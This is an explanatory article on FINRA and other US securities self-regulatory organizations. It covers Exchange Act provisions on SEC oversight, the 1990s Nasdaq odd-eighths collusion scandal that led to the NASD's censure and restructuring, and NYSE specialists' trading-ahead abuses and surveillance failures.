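# FINRA and Other Securities Self-Regulatory Organizations as Delegated Enforcers

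## What a securities self-regulatory organization is and how the SEC supervises it

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes binding rules for its own industry and punishes those who break them, under the supervision of a government agency. In the American securities business, the SROs are the stock and options exchanges, the clearing agencies that settle trades, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit corporation that oversees the firms through which the public buys shares and bonds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises them. The legal basis for this arrangement is the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 (the Exchange Act), which Congress has amended many times.

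FINRA's members are broker-dealers. Federal law defines a broker as a business that carries out securities transactions for other people, and a dealer as one that buys and sells for its own account. Many firms do both. An exchange is a marketplace that brings buyers and sellers together. When a customer orders a hundred shares, the broker sends the order to an exchange or fills it elsewhere, with another dealer or from its own inventory. Firms can cheat at every step. A broker can buy for itself first and push up the price the customer pays, a dealer can post a quotation it doesn't intend to honor, and either can misuse customers' money. Catching this requires inspecting books, searching trading data and bringing charges. The SEC has the power to do all of it, but Congress gave the first-line work to the SROs.

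### Why Congress left the first line to private bodies

Private rules for securities trading are much older than the SEC. FINRA's *Our History* traces them to the 1790s, when groups of traders in New York and Philadelphia agreed to follow rules they had written themselves. Over the next century, the New York Stock Exchange and its regional rivals gained the power to make and enforce rules for their members. When Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the crash of 1929 and the start of the Depression, it left this disciplinary work with the exchanges rather than giving it to the new agency, but required them to register with the SEC and accept its supervision. Section 5 of the Exchange Act, as set out in the U.S. Code, backs the registration requirement by making it unlawful for a broker or dealer to trade on an exchange that has neither registered nor obtained an exemption.

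Trading off the exchanges, in informal networks of dealers, still had to be addressed. The SEC studied the problem and consulted the dealers' associations, and in 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which added section 15A to the Exchange Act. It let associations of broker-dealers register with the SEC much as exchanges did, and discipline their members under the SEC's supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became FINRA in 2007, registered in 1939 and began to censure, fine and expel firms.

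FINRA explains Congress's 1938 decision to let dealers regulate themselves through an association partly on the grounds that dealers knew their trade better than a young agency could, and partly on the grounds that Congress could avoid enlarging the SEC or charging the taxpayer. FINRA has an interest in this account, but the cost argument at least is plausible, because the SEC was only four years old and the dealers were scattered across the country. A further reason is that a federal statute can forbid fraud, but an association can also require its members to observe "just and equitable principles of trade", and so can punish conduct that is unethical but not criminal. That phrase goes back to the traders of the 1790s and is still in FINRA's rules. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when the Maloney Act passed, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun behind the door, which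 it hoped never to use.

An SRO inspects the same firms that supply its expertise and money. Most of the Exchange Act's provisions on SROs are meant to address this conflict of interest.

### Today's SROs, and who must join FINRA

The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organization Rulemaking* page, which the agency last reviewed on November 5, 2026, lists 29 national securities exchanges, but 21 of them appear from their names to belong to just four groups: Cboe, Nasdaq, NYSE and MIAX. The clearing agencies include the Depository Trust Company and the Options Clearing Corporation. The Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board (MSRB) writes rules for dealers in state and city bonds but leaves their enforcement to others. Under the U.S. Code, it is an SRO only for a few purposes, chiefly the SEC's control over its rules. FINRA is the only registered securities association on the SEC's list.

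Section 15(b)(8), as the SEC paraphrases it, bars a registered broker or dealer from carrying out securities transactions unless it belongs to a registered association or trades solely on an exchange of which it is a member. FINRA is the only registered association, so a firm that does not trade solely on such an exchange must join FINRA.

Firms once had more choice about membership. In the NASD's early decades, a firm could stay out if it could tolerate the commercial disadvantage, and from the mid-1960s the SEC regulated such firms directly. Congress ended that option in 1983, but a broad exemption survived for firms that traded only with their own money, and some of them became very large electronic trading firms. When the SEC (2023) narrowed the exemption, its chair, Gary Gensler, described exempt firms that traded hundreds of billions of dollars a month. The release in the Federal Register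 (2023) rescinded the exemption for proprietary trading and left two narrow exceptions, both for firms that carry no customer accounts and belong to at least one exchange. Such a firm may trade away from its own exchanges without joining FINRA if the trades result solely from an exchange rerouting its orders to comply with the rules that protect better-priced quotations elsewhere, or if they solely complete the stock part of a combined stock-and-option order.

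### Registration: sections 6 and 15A

An organization applies to the SEC to register as an exchange under section 6 of the Exchange Act or as an association under section 15A. Section 19, codified as *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, sets the procedure and gives the SEC most of its powers over the organization after registration. Under section 19(a), the SEC publishes the application, takes comments, and within ninety days either grants registration or opens proceedings to deny it. On paper, the SEC has little discretion, because it must register an applicant that meets the Act's conditions and reject one that does not.

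Federal law sets detailed conditions for an association. It must be large and widespread enough to do its job, and able to enforce both federal securities law and its own rules. It must admit any registered broker-dealer, though it may exclude those with bad records or poor qualifications, and it must allocate its fees equitably. Its rules must be designed to prevent fraud and manipulation and to protect investors. They may not be designed to fix commissions or minimum profits, and they may not burden competition more than the Act's purposes require. Many of these conditions are meant to keep the association from becoming a cartel, which could easily happen when an industry group has the power to expel competitors.

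Two of the conditions matter most in later disputes. The first, fair representation, is in section 15A(b)(4) and requires that members have a fair say in choosing the directors and running the association. The same paragraph gives the public much less. It requires only that one or more directors represent issuers and investors and have no connection to a member firm or any other broker-dealer, so a large board with a single such director would comply. Any stronger public presence has to come from outside this provision, and at the NASD it came from an SEC enforcement action in 1996. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), FINRA has now asked the SEC to let it return to an industry majority. It needs the SEC's permission because the Act counts an SRO's bylaws among its rules.

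The other condition, in sections 15A(b)(8) and 15A(h), is fair procedure. Before it disciplines anyone, the association must bring specific charges, notify the accused, let them defend themselves and keep a record. A decision to punish must state what the firm or person did, which provision the conduct violated, and the sanction and the reason for it. The association may act first and hold the hearing afterwards only in narrow cases, such as when a firm's financial trouble endangers its customers.

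Section 6 sets nearly the same terms for exchanges, but it does not require an exchange's members to be geographically spread out, and it lets the exchange cap their number.

### Rules: sections 19(b) and 19(c)

To adopt a rule, an SRO must file the text with the SEC under section 19(b), along with a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The SEC then publishes a notice and invites comments. It normally cannot approve the rule in the first 30 days after publication. By day 45, counting from publication, it must approve the rule, disapprove it, or open formal proceedings to consider disapproval. It can extend this deadline to day 90 if it gives reasons or the SRO agrees. Once it opens proceedings, it must decide by day 180, or by day 240 with a further extension. If it misses the deadline at either stage, the rule counts as approved.

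The SEC must approve a rule proposed by an SRO if it finds the rule consistent with the Exchange Act and the SEC's regulations under it, even if SEC staff would have written the rule differently. If the SEC cannot make that finding, it must disapprove the rule.

On January 22, 2026, for example, FINRA filed a proposal to amend Rule 5110, which governs the terms underwriters may take in public offerings, and Rule 5123, which covers private placements (sales of securities to selected investors without a public offering). On April 23, according to a copy of the order on Bureauify (2026), a site that reposts government notices, the SEC opened proceedings to decide whether to approve or disapprove the proposal. That was 91 days after the filing, so the SEC must have used the extension. The statute then gave it until early autumn to decide. At this stage the SEC sends the SRO its possible grounds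 for disapproval and gives it an opportunity for a hearing, and the SRO can defend the proposal, amend it or withdraw it. On August 19, 2026, an exchange in the Cboe group withdrew a proposal to list shares of a private credit trust, after the SEC had opened proceedings on July 6. If the SEC approves a FINRA proposal, FINRA announces the date it takes effect, and from then on a member that breaks the new rule can be disciplined.

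Many proposed rule changes take effect faster. The same SEC list includes a stock index proposal from two NYSE exchanges, for which the agency published the notice and accelerated approval in a single release. Three kinds of change take effect on filing, without approval: interpretations of existing rules, fees, and matters of internal administration. The SEC then has 60 days to suspend the change and open proceedings on it. Nasdaq GEMX, an options exchange, changed its schedule of FINRA fees this way, according to a January 2026 SEC release.

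Congress tilted this balance toward the SROs in 2010. *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, PolicyRisk's reprint of section 19, includes notes on the earlier version. Under that version, the SEC's first deadline was 35 days, and it could strike down an immediately effective rule and make the SRO file again. Today it can only suspend such a rule while it decides. Congress also introduced automatic approval in 2010, so a private body's rule can now bind thousands of firms because the SEC missed a deadline. That should trouble anyone who thinks the delegation is lawful because the SEC approves the rules.

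Under Section 19(c), the SEC may use its own rulemaking to add to an SRO's rules, delete from them or strike them out, without the SRO's consent. It must publish the text of the change and its reasons, and hear both oral and written argument. The resulting rule counts as the SRO's, not the SEC's, so the SRO must enforce it even if it opposed the change. The power covers exchanges and associations but not clearing agencies.

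### Discipline: sections 19(d) and 19(e)

Suppose FINRA's enforcement staff accuse a firm of failing to supervise a broker who traded excessively in customers' accounts. Most firms settle such charges, but this one contests the charge, and the case goes to a hearing panel, which normally consists of a hearing officer on FINRA's staff and two people from the industry. The panel finds against the firm and fines it $500,000. The firm appeals to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeals body, which can lower, keep or raise the fine. The council upholds the fine, and FINRA's board declines to review the case. The decision is now final within FINRA.

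Section 19(d) requires FINRA to notify the SEC of every final sanction. The firm has 30 days to apply for review, and the SEC can also take up a case on its own motion. Under the U.S. Code, an application does not automatically delay the penalty, but FINRA's own Rule 9370 delays fines and suspensions until the SEC has ruled. The rule does not delay bars or expulsions.

Under section 19(e), the SEC must determine whether the firm did what FINRA found, whether that conduct violated the provisions FINRA cited, and whether those provisions, and the way FINRA applied them, are consistent with the purposes of the Exchange Act. It may decide this solely on the record of FINRA's hearing. If the answer to any of these questions is no, the SEC must set the fine aside. If all the answers are yes, it can still cancel or reduce a fine that it considers excessive, oppressive, or an unnecessary burden on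 competition. If the SEC affirms the fine, section 25 gives the firm 60 days to petition the federal court of appeals for the circuit of its principal place of business or for the District of Columbia. The court treats the SEC's findings of fact as conclusive if substantial evidence supports them, so the firm's best arguments are usually about law.

This is a lot of review for the accused, but it can work only in their favor. The SEC may lower an SRO's sanction but has no power under section 19(e) to increase it. A decision not to bring charges never reaches the SEC by this route, because section 19(d) covers only sanctions, refusals of membership and limits on access to services. In 2005, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the NASD had no right to challenge an SEC order overturning its discipline of a broker. The appeal route therefore protects firms from an SRO that is too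 harsh, but the SEC has to use other tools to deal with one that is too friendly to its members.

### The duty to enforce, and sanctions on the SRO: sections 19(g) and 19(h)

Section 19(g) requires every SRO to obey the Exchange Act and its own rules, and to enforce them against its members unless it has a reasonable justification or excuse. An SRO that fails to do so violates federal law itself. Each exchange and association must therefore examine its members as well as enforce the law against them, according to an SEC notice (Federal Register, 2025). Taken literally, this duty would subject a firm that belonged to a dozen exchanges to a dozen inspections on the same subject. Section 17(d) lets SROs avoid this by agreeing, with the SEC's approval, that one of them will take over a common task for the rest. The notice concerned such a plan, whose parties included several NYSE exchanges, the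 Investors Exchange and the Long-Term Stock Exchange.

Under Section 19(h), after notice and a hearing, the SEC can censure an SRO, limit its activities, suspend its registration for up to twelve months or revoke it. The grounds include a failure to enforce the rules against members. The SEC can also censure an SRO's officers and directors or remove them from office if they willfully broke the rules, willfully abused their authority or failed without excuse to enforce compliance.

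Revoking registration, the heaviest of these sanctions, would be disruptive but possible for one of the 29 exchanges. It is a much less credible threat against FINRA. Section 15(b)(8) requires most broker-dealers to belong to a registered association in order to trade, and FINRA is the only one, so revocation would immediately put much of the industry out of business unless the SEC exempted the firms or Congress intervened. The sanctions the SEC can realistically use against FINRA are censure, limits on its activities, conditions it accepts in a settlement, and removal of its officers. The 1996 case against the NASD is the main test of how well these sanctions work.

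### What the 1975 amendments added

The SEC gained much of this control over exchanges in 1975. Before then, it could ask an exchange to change its rules on certain listed subjects, and could order the change after a hearing if the exchange refused, but exchanges did not need its advance approval for rule changes. The SEC also could not review an exchange's discipline of a particular member. The Supreme Court noted this lack of review in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), in which a Texas dealer had lost his private wires to the exchange's members without learning why. The SEC already had more control over the NASD, because the Maloney Act let it disapprove the NASD's rules and hear appeals from its penalties.

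The Securities Acts Amendments of 1975 put exchanges and associations under one regime. They created the modern section 19, which requires the SEC's advance approval of SRO rules and gives it general power to rewrite them, review all final discipline, and sanction an SRO that fails to enforce. They also expanded section 6 to eight explicit conditions for registering an exchange, according to the section's notes as reprinted by CustomsMobile. Congress redrafted the conditions for associations to match and to accommodate the newly created MSRB, according to the notes to section 15A in the U.S. Code.

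The amendments also ended the fixed minimum commissions that members of the New York Stock Exchange had charged customers since the eighteenth century and that the exchange had enforced through discipline. Section 6(e) forbade exchanges to fix commissions from June 4, 1975, with a short grace period for some work on the trading floor and a narrow exception allowing the SEC to permit a schedule it found reasonable. The country's best-established self-regulator had used its authority over members to keep prices up for nearly two centuries, including forty years under SEC supervision.

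### Statutory disqualification and exclusion from the trade

Under the Exchange Act, a "statutory disqualification" is a record that gives an SRO grounds to keep a person or firm out. The definition, in Section 3(a)(39), covers anyone whom an SRO has expelled or is currently suspending or barring, and anyone under an order of the SEC, the futures regulator or a foreign counterpart that revokes or suspends their registration. It also covers people convicted of any felony, financial or not, in the ten years before they apply, and people who lied about something important in an application to an SRO. A firm also becomes disqualified if it employs someone it knows, or should know, is barred.

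Under section 15A(g)(2), FINRA may refuse a disqualified applicant but is required to do so only if the SEC orders it. Before admitting one, FINRA must give the SEC 30 days' notice.

A firm that FINRA expels is left with a narrow business of trading on whichever exchanges will still have it. Section 15(b)(8) immediately forbids it to trade anywhere except on exchanges of which it is a member. That rules out most bonds, which change hands between dealers. The firm also can't sell mutual funds or private placements, fill share orders off an exchange, or send them to an exchange it has not joined. It may lose its exchange memberships too, since expulsion from one SRO is a disqualification at all of them, and section 6(d)(3) lets an exchange suspend the firm summarily on that ground alone. Section 15A(e) also allows FINRA to make its members deal with outside professionals on the same terms as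 the public, with no dealer's discount. A bar is worse for an individual, because no FINRA member may employ them as a broker. These sanctions are most like the disbarment of a lawyer, and the threat of them explains why a private body with no police or prisons can get its members to open their books.

### Trade associations, agencies and auditors

Securities firms also have an ordinary trade association, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which speaks for its members on policy. In November 2026, it backed a plan to bring the SROs' shared database of orders and trades under the SEC's direct control (*SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail*, Traders Magazine, 2026). A firm that dislikes SIFMA's positions can resign and keep trading, whereas FINRA can fine the same firm, and resigning from FINRA would force it to stop most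 of its trading.

FINRA resembles a government agency, but its staff are not federal employees, its money comes from the industry rather than Congress, and it cannot send anyone to prison. The law defines a member as a broker or dealer that "agrees to be regulated" by the association, though a firm that refuses must give up most of the securities business. When the SEC was preparing to narrow the membership exemption for proprietary traders, FINRA argued in a comment letter that wider compulsory membership would not turn it into a state actor, meaning a body that the Constitution binds as it binds the government. The broker-dealer Alpine Securities has since taken the constitutional question to court.

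Like a hired auditor, FINRA is paid by the firms it inspects. But a company chooses its auditor and can replace one it finds too strict, while a broker-dealer cannot switch to a more lenient version of FINRA. FINRA therefore does not risk losing any single firm by being strict, although its members collectively help to choose its board. FINRA's examiners also do more than give an opinion on a set of accounts, as an auditor does. They can demand records that a firm would rather not show them and pass what they find to colleagues who bring charges.

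## The Nasdaq price-fixing scandal and the split of NASD, 1994–1996

In August 1996, the SEC used section 19(h) to censure the NASD for failing to enforce the law against its own members, who were dealers on Nasdaq. The NASD had founded this electronic stock market in 1971, and it both owned and policed it. For years the dealers had followed a custom that kept trading costs high. The NASD had had enough information to investigate since 1990, but the inquiries began only after two finance professors noticed something unusual in the price quotations.

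### Quotes in eighths of a dollar

Nasdaq had no trading floor. For each stock, competing dealers called market makers displayed a bid, the price at which they would buy, and a higher ask, the price at which they would sell. The highest bid and the lowest ask were the inside quotes, and the gap between them was the inside spread. In an example from the SEC, one dealer quotes $20 bid and $20¾ ask, another $20¼ and $21, and a third $20½ and $21¼. Each dealer's own spread is 75 cents, but the inside spread is 25 cents, because the best bid is $20½ and the best ask is $20¾.

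Most prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. If every dealer avoids odd eighths (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8), every bid and ask is a multiple of 25 cents. The difference between them is too, so the inside spread cannot narrow to 12.5 cents.

A customer who buys 1,000 shares at an ask of $20.25 and immediately sells them at a bid of $20 loses $250, before any commission. If one dealer raised its bid to $20.125, the loss would fall to $125. Small investors usually paid the full spread, while large institutions could often negotiate better prices, though they started from the same inside quotes.

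Dealers could profit from a wide inside spread without displaying the best price themselves, because they normally filled their customers' orders in-house at the inside price, whichever dealer was quoting it. A dealer that raised the best bid by an eighth of a dollar therefore raised what all its rivals had to pay their own customers, and might attract few extra orders.

### The odd-eighths study

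In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found virtually no odd-eighth quotes in 70 of them, including Apple Computer and Lotus Development. They compared these with 100 stocks of similar price and market value on the New York and American exchanges, in charts that Eisenbeiss (2002) later reproduced. The original data covered 1991, and they then found the same pattern in 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994).

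Coarse prices can have an innocent explanation. The economist Lawrence Harris had argued that traders settle on a limited set of prices because it makes negotiation quicker. Christie and Schultz found that neither this theory nor trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads could explain the missing eighths. They raised the possibility that dealers were tacitly colluding, but stressed that they had no conclusive proof. Richard Ketchum, the NASD's chief operating officer and later head of FINRA, told the Los Angeles Times that the study was "irresponsible" and "slanderous".

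The newspaper's report appeared on May 26, 1994. The next day, dealers in Microsoft, Amgen and Cisco began to use odd eighths, and spreads fell by nearly half. Apple followed one trading day later. In *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found that virtually all dealers in Apple and Microsoft had switched in unison.

Publicity may not have been the only reason dealers narrowed their spreads. On May 24, a senior NASD executive had urged more than 100 representatives of market makers to narrow them, at a meeting in the offices of the investment bank Bear Stearns. Whatever the cause, the cost of dealing in Microsoft shares had not halved overnight, so costs alone cannot explain the old spread.

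### The innocent explanations, and the tapes

The NASD and the dealers blamed wide spreads on the Small Order Execution System (SOES), which automatically filled small orders at the displayed quotes. They said dealers needed wide spreads as protection against firms that used the system aggressively. In January 1994, the NASD reduced the volume that dealers had to accept through SOES, but spreads did not narrow. The NASD executive at the Bear Stearns meeting pointed this out to the dealers.

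*Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (Godek, 1996) offered a better explanation based on preference trading, in which a broker sends orders to a chosen dealer rather than to whoever has the best quote. A dealer then gains little by improving its price, and the SEC accepted that this could weaken the incentive to compete. Godek also argued that each stock's economic characteristics explained its price fractions, and that the pattern across stocks was stable over time. This is hard to reconcile with the findings of *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks* (Christie and Schultz, 1999), which studied 67 stocks whose dealers began using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped. The switch was often complete within a day, faster than a stock's economic characteristics usually change, and spreads changed dramatically with it.

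The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of academics, doubted that Nasdaq dealers could sustain collusion. The doubt was reasonable, since 512 firms were making markets on Nasdaq at the end of 1995, and the average stock had eleven dealers. Anyone alleging collusion had to show how so many competitors could enforce it on one another.

For the Department of Justice's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al.* (1996), antitrust investigators took more than 225 depositions and listened to about 4,500 hours of dealers' telephone calls, which some firms had recorded in the ordinary course of business. Traders testified that senior colleagues had taught them a convention at least thirty years old. Under this convention, a dealer whose spread was 75 cents or more had to quote in even eighths. To use odd eighths, it first had to cut its spread below 75 cents, which exposed it to more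 unwanted trades. Christie and Schultz had noticed the missing odd eighths but had not detected this rule because they lacked data on individual dealers' spreads.

This rule was easy to enforce because Nasdaq displayed quotes openly, and every dealer could see at once who had broken it. Offenders received telephone calls, some friendly and some abusive. In one recording, a trader complains that a rival who is quoting in eighths is "embarrassing your firm". Some dealers also refused to trade with offenders, which was a serious threat because firms relied on one another to offload unwanted stock. In another call, two trading assistants agreed that they would like to quote in eighths but would not do so, in order to keep the spread and the profits.

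The same dealers used odd eighths more often on Instinet, an anonymous electronic system open to dealers and institutions but not to small investors. The Department of Justice looked at ten heavily traded stocks in which odd eighths rarely appeared on Nasdaq in May 1994, and found that dealers used them 40 to 50 percent of the time on Instinet. Rivals could not see who had posted an Instinet quote, and its price did not change what dealers owed their retail customers. Preference trading might explain some of the difference between the two systems, but it does not explain the telephone calls.

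The investigators found no evidence that the dealers had ever met and agreed on the convention. The government argued that the custom, however it began, had become the kind of shared commitment that antitrust law treats as an agreement. The Roundtable's doubts about a conventional cartel were therefore compatible with the evidence, because dealers who had all learned the custom and could monitor it on a screen did not need to meet to establish it.

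The convention's cost to investors is less certain. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied 472 stocks that moved to the New York or American exchange and found that spreads fell much more where dealers had avoided odd eighths. Barclay was a consultant to the investors suing the dealers. *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?* extended the sample to 1,044 moves and disputed the inference, partly because exchanges and Nasdaq set their quotes differently. The Department's own figures avoid that problem because they cover 224 leading stocks that stayed on Nasdaq. The average inside spread of those stocks fell from 44 cents in December 1993 to 32 cents in March 1996, although other market conditions may explain part of the fall.

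On July 17, 1996, 24 firms settled with the Department without admitting wrongdoing. They agreed not to follow the convention or harass dealers who narrowed spreads. Each firm also had to record and review at least 3.5 percent of its traders' hours, up to 70 hours a week. Officials could arrive unannounced to listen in. The law gave the government no power to recover damages in such a case, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 24 Major Nasdaq Securities Firms with Fixing Transaction Costs* (1996). Investors sought damages in class actions in New York, which the dealers settled for a little over $1 billion. Judge Robert Sweet gave the settlement final approval in 1998.

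### What the NASD already knew

Christie and Schultz had worked from market quotations and had no access to the dealers' calls or the NASD's meetings. The NASD had far better information. Its Market Maker Price Movement Reports recorded every dealer's quotes in every Nasdaq stock, and the Department used them to build its statistical case. NASD staff had also heard dealers describe the convention.

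In 1989, the New York Stock Exchange tried to lure away a Nasdaq company by pointing to Nasdaq's wide spreads. The NASD's Trading Committee, which consisted largely of market makers, discussed the matter on June 27, 1990. One member called the convention an "ethic", and two others said that anyone who narrowed the spread could expect telephone calls. Staff from the NASD's legal and market surveillance departments attended the meeting. The committee decided the issue was an internal matter for a traders' trade association, and the NASD did not investigate.

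Senior management had the evidence by 1992. An NASD executive who had been studying spreads reported in a June 30 memorandum that the average spread had risen from 22.6 cents in early 1989 to 36.9 cents in May 1992. The memorandum described the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who narrowed spreads, and recommended that the NASD protect those dealers from harassment. The NASD again did not investigate. When *Forbes* reported on the harassing calls in August 1993, the same executive told colleagues, "I believe this to be true."

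After the professors' findings became public, the NASD denied them and sponsored research to discredit them. The SEC found that before hiring an outside economist, the NASD sometimes ran preliminary studies to see what the economist was likely to conclude. One contract let the NASD suppress the results by paying $1,000.

The NASD saw wide spreads mainly as a commercial problem, because they might lead companies to list elsewhere. It urged dealers to narrow their spreads and adopted a rule that limited each dealer's spread to 125 percent of the average of the three narrowest. The SEC thought this rule may have made matters worse, since a dealer who narrowed its spread could force its rivals to narrow theirs, which gave them another reason to object.

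So the NASD had the means to detect the convention, but it had left the matter to people who profited from the convention. Outsiders could expose the problem because quotations were easy to obtain and showed a stark pattern, but they could not have found everything this way. Dealers also moved their quotes as favors to one another and shared confidential information about customers' orders, and investigators pieced much of this together from the tapes.

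### Market makers in the enforcement process

Member firms always held a majority on the NASD's board, and committees of industry members did much of the organization's daily work. In each district, one committee decided whether staff could bring a disciplinary case, then judged the case, and ruled on membership applications. Market makers were heavily represented on these bodies, so they could influence which of their competitors the NASD admitted or punished.

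They particularly wanted action against the firms that traded heavily through SOES. The NASD made SOES violations a priority, listed a special telephone number for reporting them, and sent examiners on sweeps. In New York, committees made up largely of people from market-making firms delayed applicants who seemed likely to trade on SOES, and pressed for restrictions on them that the NASD's rules did not authorize. The SEC was careful not to clear the SOES firms of wrongdoing, but it objected to the imbalance in the NASD's enforcement.

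The NASD gave much less attention to the rules that bound market makers. Dealers had to honor their displayed quotes, but the NASD acted only on written complaints, took months to resolve them, and usually imposed a caution or a small fine. In 1994, SOES firms filed several thousand such complaints, and an NASD committee dismissed most of them using criteria that conflicted with the rule. From 1991 through 1994, the NASD brought only six formal cases for dishonored quotes against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included most of the largest firms. It brought thirteen in 1995, after learning of the SEC's concern.

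The NASD also neglected late trade reports. Dealers had 90 seconds to report a trade, and a delay could let them trade on news that the market didn't yet have. From February through December 1994, dealers reported at least 3.6 percent of Nasdaq trades late, compared with 0.09 percent on the New York Stock Exchange. SEC staff found many violations in data that the NASD already held.

A 1992 memorandum gives some idea of the attitude behind this record. In it, a senior NASD executive congratulated staff on a disciplinary case by praising their service to "our market maker customers and the individual investor".

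### The Rudman committee and the SEC settlement

In November 1994, the NASD's board appointed a committee under Warren Rudman, a former US senator, to review how the association governed itself and oversaw Nasdaq. Its mandate excluded the matters the SEC was investigating, so it examined the NASD's structure rather than the alleged misconduct. Its September 1995 report found that the NASD had blurred the line between regulating broker-dealers and running a stock market. The board was poorly equipped to supervise Nasdaq, and the Trading Committee, which Rudman's group called "a dealers' committee", had filled the gap.

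The committee recommended putting the market and the regulator in separate subsidiaries and giving the public at least half the seats on the parent's board and on each subsidiary's. The NASD largely agreed. It created NASD Regulation to examine and discipline firms, and the Nasdaq Stock Market to run the exchange business. On April 11, one day after the NASD filed its plan to delegate authority to the two subsidiaries, the SEC granted temporary approval in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996). People from outside the industry gained a majority on the parent's board and half the seats on each subsidiary's.

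On August 8, 1996, the SEC published its findings in a report under section 21(a) of the Exchange Act, which lets it make the results of an investigation public. It also censured the NASD, which consented without admitting or denying the findings. By the SEC's count, it had brought only four other enforcement actions against SROs in recent years, two of them in 1980. The censure itself cost the NASD little beyond embarrassment. The undertakings that came with it were much more demanding:

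- District committees lost their power to block disciplinary cases, and professional hearing officers took over the running of hearings, although industry members kept a majority on each panel.
- Staff gained independence from members' commercial interests in regulatory and disciplinary matters, and an internal audit team reported directly to the board.
- The NASD had to apply uniform criteria to membership applications and handle complaints about dishonored quotes during the trading day, while the customer could still get the trade.
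- It had to propose a rule expressly forbidding dealers to coordinate quotes or retaliate against competitors.
- It had to build an audit trail that followed each order from receipt to execution, which became the forerunner of today's industry-wide system.

The NASD committed to spend $100 million more than its 1995 level on surveillance, examination, enforcement and the audit trail. Its boards had authorized $25 million and promised the other $75 million over five years, though the NASD could ask the SEC to relax the commitment if it proved unworkable. In its statement on the settlement, the NASD (1996) called itself "a very different, and stronger, organization" than it had been a year earlier.

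The SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market. It had opened its formal inquiry only in the autumn of 1994, after the study, the lawsuits and a run of critical press reports. It also changed the trading rules, and the reforms took effect in stages from January 20, 1997, according to Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003). The reforms required dealers to display customers' orders that improved on the dealers' own quotes, and they made the best prices on systems such as Instinet part of Nasdaq's public quotation. These changes made the convention much harder to maintain, because dealers could no longer keep their better prices off the public screen.

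Peirce (2015), in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, cites the law professor Barbara Black's view that the settlement was a milestone in the NASD's change into a professional regulator largely independent of its members. Peirce, a critic of FINRA, thinks this independence left the regulator answerable to neither the industry nor the public. In 1996, though, the NASD still owned the market whose dealers it policed. NASD Regulation and the Nasdaq Stock Market had separate boards, but the NASD was the parent of both.

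## Stock exchanges become companies, and FINRA is formed in 2007

The NASD got out of the exchange business by selling its stake in Nasdaq in stages between 2000 and 2006. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had an older form of the same conflict of interest, because the firms that traded on its floor owned the body that policed them. After a trading scandal on its floor, the NYSE had by the summer of 2007 become part of a listed company and handed its oversight of brokerage firms to the NASD, which then took the name FINRA.

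### The club and its specialists

The New York Stock Exchange grew out of a 1792 agreement in which New York brokers promised to give one another preference when they traded, according to the SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004). Two centuries later, it was a not-for-profit corporation owned by its members, and it still handled about 80 percent of the trading in the shares it listed. Karmel (2007), who had been an SEC commissioner and a director of the exchange, argues in *Is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority a Government Agency?* that fixed commissions had long given members a reason to remain members and obey the exchange's rules.

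Each stock had a specialist, who traded it at a fixed post on the floor. When customers' buy and sell orders matched, the specialist had to pair them off and stay out of the trade. When no customer was available to take the other side, the specialist was supposed to trade with the firm's own money to keep prices steady. Specialists saw customers' orders on a screen before deciding whether to trade, which made it tempting to trade for the firm's profit when they were supposed to stay out.

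In interpositioning, a specialist profits by trading with two customers instead of pairing their orders. For example, if one customer wants to sell 1,000 shares and another wants to buy 1,000, the specialist could pair them at $20.02. Instead, the specialist buys from the seller at $20.00, sells to the buyer at $20.04, and keeps $40 that belonged to the customers. In trading ahead, a simpler abuse, the specialist sells the firm's own shares to the buyer at $20.04 and leaves the seller to trade with a later customer at $20.00.

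In March and July 2004, all seven specialist firms on the exchange settled with the SEC and the NYSE over such trading between 1999 and 2003. They gave up more than $158 million, the estimated harm to customers, and paid $90 million in penalties.

### What the exchange's surveillance missed

The SEC then turned to the exchange. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005), the NYSE's software for detecting trading ahead raised an alert only if the customer's order had been visible for a set time, at first 90 seconds and later 60, and the gap between the specialist's bid and ask was at least 6.25 cents. That had been the smallest price step in the late 1990s, but the exchange kept the threshold for nearly a year and a half after stocks began to trade in cents, so specialists could take a penny or two a share without setting off an alert.

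Analysts generally checked each firm's alerts for one random day a month. The exchange's internal auditors had recommended in 1996 that they draw on a full week, because some of the random days had no alerts. The surveillance department agreed, and made the change in June 2002.

Even these narrow settings produced almost 4,000 alerts from 1999 through 2002. Staff thought about three-quarters of the alerts they reviewed were probably violations, yet they referred only about 200 for investigation. The investigators confirmed the trades referred to them and rarely looked for more. When one firm attributed most of 28 instances to "inadvertent clerical error", they accepted this without interviewing the specialist or the clerk. A specialist was unlikely to trade ahead repeatedly by accident, because it took several more keystrokes than the two needed to pair customers' orders.

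Over those four years, the exchange issued six letters of admonition and 24 fines totaling about $17,500 for this conduct. Staff treated the fines like "traffic tickets" and sent no case to the enforcement division. They also ignored trades that cost a customer very little, in one case $37, because they assumed nobody would knowingly cheat for so small a sum. Such small losses, repeated many times, made up tens of millions of dollars of the harm.

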